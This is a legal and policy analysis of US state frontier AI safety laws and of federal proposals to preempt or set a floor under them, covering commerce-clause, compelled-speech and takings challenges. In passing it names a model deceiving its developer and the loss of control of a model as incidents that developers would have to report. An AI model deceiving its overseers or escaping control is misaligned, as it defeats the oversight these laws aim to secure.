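The Constitution gives Congress power over commerce among the states. Courts have long inferred from this that states can't unduly interfere with that commerce, even when Congress hasn't acted. Opponents of the frontier laws rely on this rule when they complain of a patchwork of state laws.

The leading recent case is *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), in which the Supreme Court let stand a California ban on selling pork from the offspring of sows kept in very small pens. Most of the affected farms were in other states, and producers had argued that California was in effect regulating farming in Iowa.

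Courts are strictest about state laws that discriminate against businesses from other states. The frontier laws apply the same thresholds to all developers, and California's applies largely to Californian companies. The weak point in New York's law is its exemption for academic research, which covers only accredited colleges and universities in the state. If MIT trained a frontier model and ran it partly in New York, it could have duties that Columbia would not. A court could fix this by extending or removing the exemption and leave the rest of the act in place.

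A law that doesn't discriminate can still fail if its burden on interstate commerce is "clearly excessive" compared with its local benefits. The justices in *Ross* disagreed about how to make that comparison, and three of them doubted that judges could compare such different things. If ten AI developers each spent $4 million a year on compliance, the total cost would be $40 million. The laws' benefits would match that cost if they cut the yearly chance of a $1 billion disaster by 4 percentage points, or of a $100 billion disaster by 0.04 points. Nobody can measure either reduction, so a judge would probably defer to the legislature.

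The patchwork complaint is weaker because the three frontier laws don't contradict each other; a developer can usually follow the strictest version of each rule. In *Bibb v. Navajo Freight Lines* (1959), by contrast, Illinois required trucks to have curved mudguards while Arkansas required straight ones, so a driver crossing between them had to stop and change the equipment. The Supreme Court struck down the Illinois rule.

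That might change if states start to regulate the models themselves. Developers usually release one model across the country, so if California required a safeguard that Texas had banned, they would face conflicting requirements, as the truckers did.

The remaining argument is that the laws control what people do outside the state. The pork producers wanted a nearly automatic ban on state laws with that effect, and every justice rejected it. But California's pork law applied only to meat sold in California. New York's act has a similar limit but SB 53 does not, so a Texas lab with no Californian customers, staff or offices would have a good defense against SB 53. The large developers can't plausibly claim to have no connection with California.

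California's proposed shutdown power would be much harder to defend. An order that cut off customers nationwide would go further than California's pork law, which left Iowa farmers free to sell their usual pork in other states.

### Do the laws force companies to speak?

The First Amendment limits a state's power to compel speech, including speech by companies. The frontier laws require developers to write and publish a good deal about their own models. How closely a court examines these requirements depends on what developers must write.

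The lenient test comes from *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985). A lawyer had advertised that clients who lost their cases would owe no legal fees, without mentioning that they might owe court costs. The Supreme Court held that Ohio could require him to disclose this. Under the test, a state can compel "purely factual and uncontroversial" statements about a product or service, such as those on food labels, if the rule is reasonably related to the state's interest and doesn't impose an undue burden.

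The Court refused to apply that test in *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018). California had required licensed pregnancy centers, many of which opposed abortion, to post a notice about free or low-cost state services, including abortion. The test didn't apply because the notice wasn't about the centers' own services and its subject was highly controversial. The Court ruled against the law. It also struck down a separate notice for unlicensed centers, partly because California had shown only a hypothetical harm.

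The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, went further in *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024). A California law required large social media companies to report to the attorney general on how they defined and handled subjects like hate speech and misinformation. The court found that companies would have to express opinions on contested political questions in these reports. It applied strict scrutiny, under which a state must show that its law is narrowly designed to serve a compelling interest. States rarely meet this standard, and the court found that California probably would not.

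A published risk assessment contains both facts and opinions. Imagine a transparency report with these three statements:

1. The model answered 74 percent of the questions on a chemistry exam correctly.
2. Two outside laboratories tested the model before release.
3. The remaining risk of a chemical attack is low enough to justify release.

The first two statements are facts about the company's own product, so *Zauderer* fits them well. The third is an opinion on a subject experts disagree about, and a company could argue that *X Corp.* protects it from having to publish such an opinion.

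California would have a good reply, which is that the reports in *X Corp.* covered how companies judged other people's speech, while SB 53 covers what a company's own AI models can do. SB 53 also lets developers draw their own conclusions, so a developer that honestly and reasonably believes the danger is negligible can say so. The Hugging Face break-in was not a catastrophe, but it helps the state answer the objection in *NIFLA* about hypothetical harm.

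But another Ninth Circuit case from 2024, *NetChoice v. Bonta*, could weaken California's position. The court blocked a requirement that online businesses assess whether their services might expose children to harmful material, treating the assessments as compelled opinions and applying strict scrutiny. The state can distinguish the case because those assessments were about content that children might see, which is itself protected speech. But some AI dangers also involve what a model writes, so a developer could argue that the same reasoning applies.

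Requirements to disclose bare facts in a transparency report are therefore fairly likely to survive, but courts could uphold or strike down requirements to publish the judgments in frameworks and risk summaries. If strict scrutiny applied, preventing mass deaths would surely count as a compelling interest. It would be harder to show that publication is necessary, because developers could send the same opinions to the state in confidence. Courts in New York and Illinois don't have to follow the Ninth Circuit, so the rulings on the three laws could differ.

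xAI's suit over AB 2013 should make the law clearer. On March 5, 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the training-data law because xAI had not shown that it was likely to win. Mondaq's *When Courts Become the Regulator* stresses that this did not settle whether the law is constitutional. California has told the Ninth Circuit that the law serves "an important governmental interest" in transparency, according to Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers*. A win there would help SB 53, but only so far, because a summary of datasets is mostly factual.

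### Are confidential reports safer?

*Zauderer* applies awkwardly to a report that only officials read, because the case was about what a business tells its customers. A better comparison is the duty of employers to tell the government about workplace deaths, or of drug makers to report serious side effects. Courts generally treat such duties as ordinary regulation.

A critical safety incident report belongs in that group. Explaining why an event qualifies takes some judgment, but the explanation is no more a matter of opinion than a drug maker's report that a side effect was serious.

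The quarterly summaries of risks from internal use are more open to a compelled-speech challenge because they describe what a company thinks might go wrong. Keeping them confidential doesn't remove the problem, since the assessments of risks to children in *NetChoice v. Bonta* were also confidential and the court still treated them as compelled speech. A state mandate would be easier to defend if it asked for test results and security failures and let the developer decide whether to add its opinion.

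Keeping a summary confidential removes one of a company's main complaints, that the public will mistake the state's preferred subject for the company's own message. It also makes the law look less like an attempt to shame companies into changing their views. A confidential summary is therefore probably legally safer than a published one with the same words.

A state can enforce its ban on misleading statements against a developer that lies to customers about its safeguards, because the First Amendment doesn't protect misleading advertising. A court would be much more reluctant to allow a fine against a chief executive who tells an interviewer that fears of AI catastrophe are overblown, because that remark is part of a public debate. The ban's exception for reasonable statements made in good faith should keep most such remarks out of court.

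### Do the laws take trade secrets?

The Fifth Amendment bars the government from taking property without fair compensation. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court accepted that a trade secret can be property. Publishing a trade secret destroys that property, because its value depends on competitors not knowing the secret.

xAI used this argument against AB 2013, which it called a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). The court agreed that xAI could sue before California had tried to punish it, because the state would not rule out doing so. But it found the trade-secret claim too abstract, PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* explains. xAI had to show that the particular information it would have to publish qualified as a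 trade secret, and couldn't simply say that training data is valuable.

The first part of the ruling would help a developer that wanted to challenge SB 53 early. The second part would hurt the developer's case because SB 53 is much less strict than AB 2013, the training-data law. AB 2013 has no general exception for trade secrets, while all three frontier laws let developers redact them. A company would have to explain how a law takes trade secrets that the company is allowed to redact.

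Confidential filings and audits leave slightly more room for a takings claim. A developer's internal-use summary might reveal how far its unreleased model has advanced, which would be valuable to a rival. In *Monsanto*, the Court held that disclosing data could be a taking if the government had promised to keep it secret. A state that leaked a summary might therefore owe compensation, but the requirement to submit one confidentially would be hard to challenge.

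The usual remedy for a taking is money. Even a developer that proved its claim might have to comply first and seek payment later.

### Which duties are most exposed?

These ratings are judgments about how a court is likely to rule, since no court is known to have decided a challenge to any of the three laws.

| Duty | Best argument against it | Exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting critical safety incidents | Compelled speech | Low |
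| Following the developer's own framework | Vague legal terms | Low |
| Registering and paying fees | Burden on interstate commerce | Low |
| Avoiding misleading statements | Free speech, for remarks in public debate | Low for sales claims, higher for interviews |
| Hiring an auditor, in Illinois | Cost and access to secrets | Low to moderate |
| Sending internal-use summaries to the state | Compelled opinions | Moderate |
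| Publishing a framework and risk summaries | Compelled opinions on a contested subject | Highest |
| Obeying a state shutdown order, as California has proposed | Control of business in other states | High if it reaches users nationwide |

Most of the other duties also depend on the published framework. If a court struck down only the duty to publish it, a developer might still have to write a framework and follow it, because courts usually keep the parts of a law that can work alone. But without a published framework, outside groups could not check compliance as the Midas Project did when it compared OpenAI's system cards with the company's framework. Enforcement would then depend on officials with little staff, Illinois's auditors, and employees willing to report their employers.

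New York requires more detail than California, which makes its rule more vulnerable to a First Amendment challenge. Legislatures could reduce this risk by requiring more facts and fewer opinions. Test scores and numbers of participants would fit the *Zauderer* standard much better than a general account of the company's approach to catastrophic risk.

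## Should Congress set a single rule or a minimum?

As of early December 2026, Congress has passed no law on frontier AI safety, and the California, New York and Illinois acts all stand. In 2025 some members tried to block state AI laws without replacing them. The main 2026 proposals would give developers binding federal duties, some stricter than any state's. They differ most on whether the federal law should be a ceiling that states can't exceed or a floor that they can.

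There is a strong case for a federal law, but a weaker one for preventing states from setting stricter rules, because most of the benefits would come from the federal duties, and Congress could impose those while still allowing stricter state rules.

### The moratoriums of 2025

In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states for ten years from enforcing almost any law aimed at AI, without requiring anything of developers in return. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025) warned that both the House and Senate versions would curb state bills like SB 1047 and the RAISE Act and reach far beyond frontier AI. Senators made the ban a condition of receiving federal broadband money, then tried a five-year version. On July 1 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the ban from the bill.

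The plan was unusual because it included no replacement for the state laws. The Carnegie Endowment notes that when Congress has overridden state laws in the past, it has typically set a federal rule of its own.

Republicans tried again late that year through the annual defense bill but gave up, according to *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill*. President Trump then signed his December order against state AI laws. In its March 2026 recommendations to Congress, the White House argued that states should not regulate AI development because it is "an inherently interstate phenomenon", as Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states* reports. The recommendations would have let states keep their general laws on fraud, consumer protection and children's safety.

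Just Security objects that general laws may not address AI's particular risks. For example, negligence law can compensate victims after a disaster, but it doesn't require a company to publish a safety plan or report a near miss beforehand.

### The June draft and its three-year bar

On June 4, 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* finds that the draft's requirements for frameworks and transparency reports closely followed those in the state laws. Developers would have had to report incidents to CAISI within 15 days, even if nobody had been hurt. But a model deceiving its developer would no longer have counted as an incident.

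Large developers would also have had to hire a federally licensed auditor every six months to judge whether their safeguards were adequate. Federal and state attorneys general could have sued over violations, which would have carried fines of up to $1 million a day. A company that published its framework 30 days late could have owed $30 million. SB 53 doesn't make each day a separate violation, so the same delay in California might cost $1 million.

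In exchange, states would have been barred for three years from enforcing laws "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. Trahan's office said the three frontier laws would be "federalized", according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). It also listed AB 2013, California's training-data law, and part of a California law on watermarks among those that would be preempted.

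The bar would probably have covered more than that. Bullock (2026) argues in *Congress Should Do Something* that courts would look at what a state law does in practice, whatever it claims to regulate. He expects that the bar would have blocked both Colorado's new AI law and Texas's ban on developing AI intended to produce child sexual abuse material. Laws on children's chatbots were a harder case. A state can forbid a chatbot from encouraging self-harm without mentioning training, but if the company can comply only by retraining the model, a court might treat the law as regulating development.

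Industry, civil society and labor groups opposed the draft, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. More than 200 state legislators from 42 states signed a letter against the draft's preemption clause.

### The FRONTIER Act

Obernolte and Trahan introduced a shorter bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925), on July 23 (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). Under the bill, a developer's duties would grow with its revenue and its spending on AI over the previous three years.

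| Tier | Who is in it | Added duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 operations | Transparency reports and incident reports |
| Large | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending | Published framework, registration, yearly compliance audit |
| Very large | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending | Regular assessment by a licensed independent verification organization (IVO) |

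The bill would close the biggest gap in the states' incident rules by requiring developers to report theft of a model's weights or loss of control of a model, even if nobody was hurt. Under that rule, OpenAI would almost certainly have had to report the Hugging Face break-in.

A new under secretary of commerce for AI security would set minimum requirements for frameworks, license the IVOs and receive incident reports. An IVO would judge whether the safeguards are good enough, which the Illinois auditor doesn't have to do. It would ask whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk.

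That standard is loose enough that it could allow the release of a model with a small chance of causing enormous damage. Suppose a model would bring $50 billion in benefits and had a 1 percent chance of causing $1 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $10 billion, so an assessor who simply compared that with the benefits would approve the model. Americans for Responsible Innovation also objects that the bill leaves the first decision about release to the developer, which has a strong incentive to find that the benefits outweigh the risks.

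The secretary of commerce could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order could last 45 days and a final one 90 days, with renewals, and violating an order could cost $10 million a day. This would be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model on those grounds. The developer would get a hearing and written reasons, but until the order became final, courts could hear only constitutional claims against it.

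King, a researcher at the Foundation for American Innovation, supports the bill but points out two loopholes. A company could spend well over $10 billion and still avoid the top tier because it had no sales yet. Officials could raise the computing threshold but not lower it, even if developers learned to build equally dangerous models with less computing.

### Which state laws would the FRONTIER Act remove?

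The bill would stop states from adopting or enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on developers in three areas: disclosures about catastrophic risk, outside audits, and incident reports. The ban would have no end date.

The word "new" makes the clause's effect uncertain. It could mean obligations that states create after the bill passes, which is roughly how King reads it and would leave SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Illinois act in force. It could also mean any obligation beyond the federal ones. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office supports the second reading, since it describes the clause as aimed at statutes like those three. A court would give more weight to the bill's text, which is unclear. Congress could settle this by naming the laws or adding a cutoff date.

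If the bill did preempt existing state laws, it could do so before the federal system was ready to replace them. Americans for Responsible Innovation notes that preemption would be immediate, while the market for auditors would take years to build. If the bill became law in March 2027, California could no longer enforce its framework requirement, but developers would have until March 2028 to publish the framework required by the federal law. During that year, no law would require them to follow a framework.

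Read literally, the clause would also leave states some stronger powers. It doesn't mention whistleblowers, requirements that developers be able to shut a model down, or safety standards that involve no disclosure or audit. California might no longer be able to require transparency reports but could still require developers to have a way to shut a model down. The sponsors probably didn't intend to block milder rules while allowing stricter ones, and courts could find that a shutdown requirement conflicts with the federal system.

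The revised bill won over some critics of the June draft. Public Knowledge, a consumer group, opposed the draft but now supports the bill, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Public Knowledge Calls the FRONTIER Act “the best proposal (so far)”*. Bullock called the draft "net-negative as written," but King quotes him calling the revised bill "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced."

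### The Senate draft and the November proposals

In September, senators were negotiating a tougher bill. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays a Reuters report that the draft would impose a duty of care on developers, requiring them to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and developers could challenge the decision in federal court. The draft would also override state AI laws, but it wasn't clear which ones because the senators hadn't published the text.

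The negotiators were Majority Leader John Thune, Commerce Committee chairman Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar, the senior Democrat in the talks. They disagreed over who should run the safety tests. Klobuchar wanted developers to work with government experts.

Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, had her own frontier AI framework by early October. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, a Cato Institute commentary on her framework, Londono (2026) argues that a federal framework can help consumers and industry only if it replaces state rules with a single statute.

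Two proposals on November 19 would instead set a minimum. Trahan offered revisions that would let states keep stronger laws. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released an outline of the SAFE AI Act, which would require safety frameworks, incident reports and outside checks. It would let the federal government seek civil penalties and stop a model that posed a serious and immediate danger. Jacobs called it "a floor – not a ceiling" in her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Maloy, a Republican from Utah, wants to leave room for her state to set its own safeguards. The White House had opposed a frontier AI bill in Utah in February.

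| Proposal | What developers would owe | Who would enforce it | State rules that would fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 moratorium | Nothing | Nobody | Nearly all AI-specific laws, for ten years |
| June 2026 draft | Frameworks, reports, audits every six months | CAISI; federal and state attorneys general | Laws on AI development, for three years |
| FRONTIER Act | Duties that grow by tier | Commerce Department; federal attorney general and states that opt in | Rules on catastrophic-risk disclosure, audits and incident reports, permanently |
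| September Senate draft | Duty of care | Federal government, with power to block releases | State AI laws, extent unpublished |
| SAFE AI Act outline | Frameworks, incident reports, outside checks | Federal government | No stronger state protections |

None of these is close to becoming law. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows the FRONTIER Act going to two House committees the day it was introduced, and the bill does not appear to have had a vote. Bills that haven't passed when this Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse.

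Democrats then take control of Congress, which improves the chances of a federal minimum. Cantwell is in line to replace Cruz as chair of the Commerce Committee. But most Senate bills need 60 votes, and Trump can veto whatever passes, so any law will still need Republican support.

### What would happen to the Illinois audit?

Suppose a developer with $2 billion in yearly revenue must hire its first Illinois auditor in 2028, and Congress passes a law in March 2027.

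| Type of federal law | Effect on the Illinois audit | What the company faces |
|---|---|---|
| Ceiling with no federal audit | Never starts | No required audit |
| Ceiling with a federal audit, like the FRONTIER Act on its broader reading | Never starts | A yearly federal audit from March 2028 |
| Floor | Starts in January 2028 | The Illinois audit, plus any federal one |
| Three-year bar, like the June draft | Illinois can't enforce it until March 2030 | Federal audits every six months from March 2028; the Illinois audit returns in 2030 unless Congress extends the bar |

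Under the three-year bar, the company could have had five federal audits by March 2030. That is more scrutiny than Illinois alone would have given it, so a temporary bar isn't always a loss for safety. The main danger is the case in the first row, where a ceiling copied from SB 53 would cancel the only state audit requirement without replacing it.

The floor needn't mean two audits, because Illinois would accept a suitable federal rule with equally strict ones.

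### A patchwork, or already a national standard?

The three existing state laws on frontier safety are nearly identical, and a developer can comply with all of them at once, though future laws could conflict. The FRONTIER Act's sponsors present it as a way to resolve conflicting state rules. Representative Scott Peters, a California Democrat, prefers it to a "fifty-state patchwork", according to Capitol Releases.

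OpenAI has called this pattern "reverse federalism," in which matching state laws become a working national standard before Congress acts. The evidence mostly supports the description. CSIS sees an emerging consensus around published safety frameworks, which also appear in the Michigan and Massachusetts bills. Congress has also been copying the states. Bullock finds that the June draft took some of its transparency provisions almost word for word from SB 53.

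But the states could easily diverge from this standard. If California adopts its agency's November recommendations, it will require independent testing and a shutdown capability that New York and Illinois don't. The laws still wouldn't conflict, since developers could build the shutdown system once and use it everywhere. However, developers would be following California's rule nationwide without any vote by the other 49 states. Opponents of state laws can fairly object to this, and their objection will grow stronger as the rules get stricter.

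### The case for one rule

The simplest argument for a single rule is that it would reduce duplicate paperwork. From 2027, a large developer will have to file 12 internal-use summaries a year, one per quarter in each of three states. That would rise to 200 if all 50 states copied the requirement. If each additional state cost $100,000 a year in fees and lawyers' time, another 47 would cost $4.7 million a year, or nearly 1 percent of revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold. This would be a nuisance for the smallest covered companies but trivial for the largest. A single federal filing that every state accepted would remove the duplication without limiting what states can require.

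Expertise is a better argument for federal oversight. Bullock doubts that Illinois can run a complex audit program for companies in other states. The Illinois act does not explicitly let officials write detailed audit rules, and he expects auditors to compete for clients by causing them the least trouble. A federal agency could license auditors, set minimum standards and revoke the licenses of any that do poor work. It could also use classified information about weapons.

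This is a convincing reason for Congress to pass a federal law, but not to stop Illinois from requiring an audit too. A federal agency would have the same expertise if the law set only a minimum.

The new agency might also be weak, and *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* criticizes the bill for this. The June draft had put CAISI in charge and authorized $100 million a year for it, ten times its current budget. Bullock notes that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has generally been skeptical of AI safety concerns, so even a well-funded office might not enforce much at first.

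Supporters of preemption also warn that state rules could slow American companies in the race with China. The current laws give little support to this warning, since no state agency can delay a release on safety grounds and a few million dollars in compliance costs won't decide who builds the best model. State laws are hard to enforce against a Chinese lab with no American business, but a federal law would be about as hard to enforce. The argument would be stronger against a state cap on AI-run research, which could hold back a company's main way of improving its models. A decision with that much effect on national security probably belongs to Congress.

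### The case for leaving states free to go further

Three states passed frontier AI laws in less than ten months, while Congress passed none. If a federal ceiling turned out to be too weak, states couldn't set stricter rules, and Congress might take years to raise it. Bullock fears that a bill passed in 2026 could lock in rules that are good now but inadequate for later models. Barring state laws for only three years reduces this risk, though AI can change a lot in that time. Three years ago, no company had released a model that could reason at length before answering.

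State experiments have also improved the federal bills. Illinois adopted a yearly audit requirement and New York a shorter reporting deadline, and lawmakers can now compare them with California's approach. A permanent federal ceiling would end such experiments in the areas it covers. The benefit is limited so far because neither rule has taken effect, so there are few results to compare.

State enforcement is a safeguard in case federal officials lose interest. The FRONTIER Act partly keeps this safeguard by letting state attorneys general sue under the federal law. But in cases about IVO assessments, a federal lawsuit would block or pause a state's suit over the same violations. If the Justice Department sued first and accepted a mild settlement, states might be unable to sue over those violations.

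### Is SB 53 strong enough to copy?

Copying SB 53 into federal law would be the easiest compromise, since the main developers already follow it, but it would change little. Bullock notes that a company can comply by publishing documents that cover the required subjects and reveal almost nothing, and cites xAI's bare framework as an example. The law also did not clearly cover the Hugging Face break-in.

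Americans for Responsible Innovation opposed a federal copy of SB 53 because the California law's verification is weak. A copy would still be useful if states could require more, because it would add a federal enforcer and remain in force if a court struck down California's law. But it would be worse than current law if it barred states from going further, since it would end the Illinois audits and New York's 72-hour deadline and stop California from fixing SB 53.

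Bullock would accept what he calls one-to-one preemption, in which Congress removes state rules on transparency, audits and incidents only in exchange for strong federal rules on the same subjects. That trade is reasonable if the state rules stay in force until the federal ones take effect and the ban on state rules expires unless Congress renews it, but the FRONTIER Act meets neither condition.

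### What developers and the public want

Most large developers have asked for a single national rule, though their proposals sometimes differ. In submissions to the White House in March 2025, OpenAI asked for relief from state AI bills in return for voluntary cooperation with the government, and Google asked Congress to preempt state rules on frontier models. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, later said that state-by-state regulation would bring the industry to a halt. Meta has funded a political group that opposes state AI rules.

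OpenAI's position has since become less clear. The company praises state laws that match one another and has asked California to strengthen SB 53. But its president, Greg Brockman, helped fund Leading the Future, a political group that set out to defeat Alex Bores, the New York legislator who wrote the RAISE Act.

Anthropic opposed the ten-year moratorium. In a *New York Times* essay in June 2025, Dario Amodei called it too blunt and proposed a federal transparency standard that could replace state laws. Anthropic therefore objects to preemption only when no federal standard replaces the state laws. It later gave $20 million to a group that supports candidates who favor AI safeguards.

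Polls show clear support for regulating AI but give less evidence about who should write the rules. In a 2025 Gallup survey with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a research group, 80 percent of US adults wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that slowed development. In a Pew Research Center survey the same year, 58 percent worried more that the government would not go far enough in regulating AI, while 21 percent worried more that it would go too far. Neither question was about whether Congress or the states should regulate AI.

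A 2025 poll by the Institute for Family Studies, which campaigned against preemption, found that opponents of blocking state AI laws outnumbered supporters by about three to one, with many people undecided. That helps explain why the moratoriums failed. The poll is weaker evidence of public opinion on the FRONTIER Act, because people who oppose blocking state laws with nothing in return might accept it in exchange for federal audits and a power to stop dangerous models.
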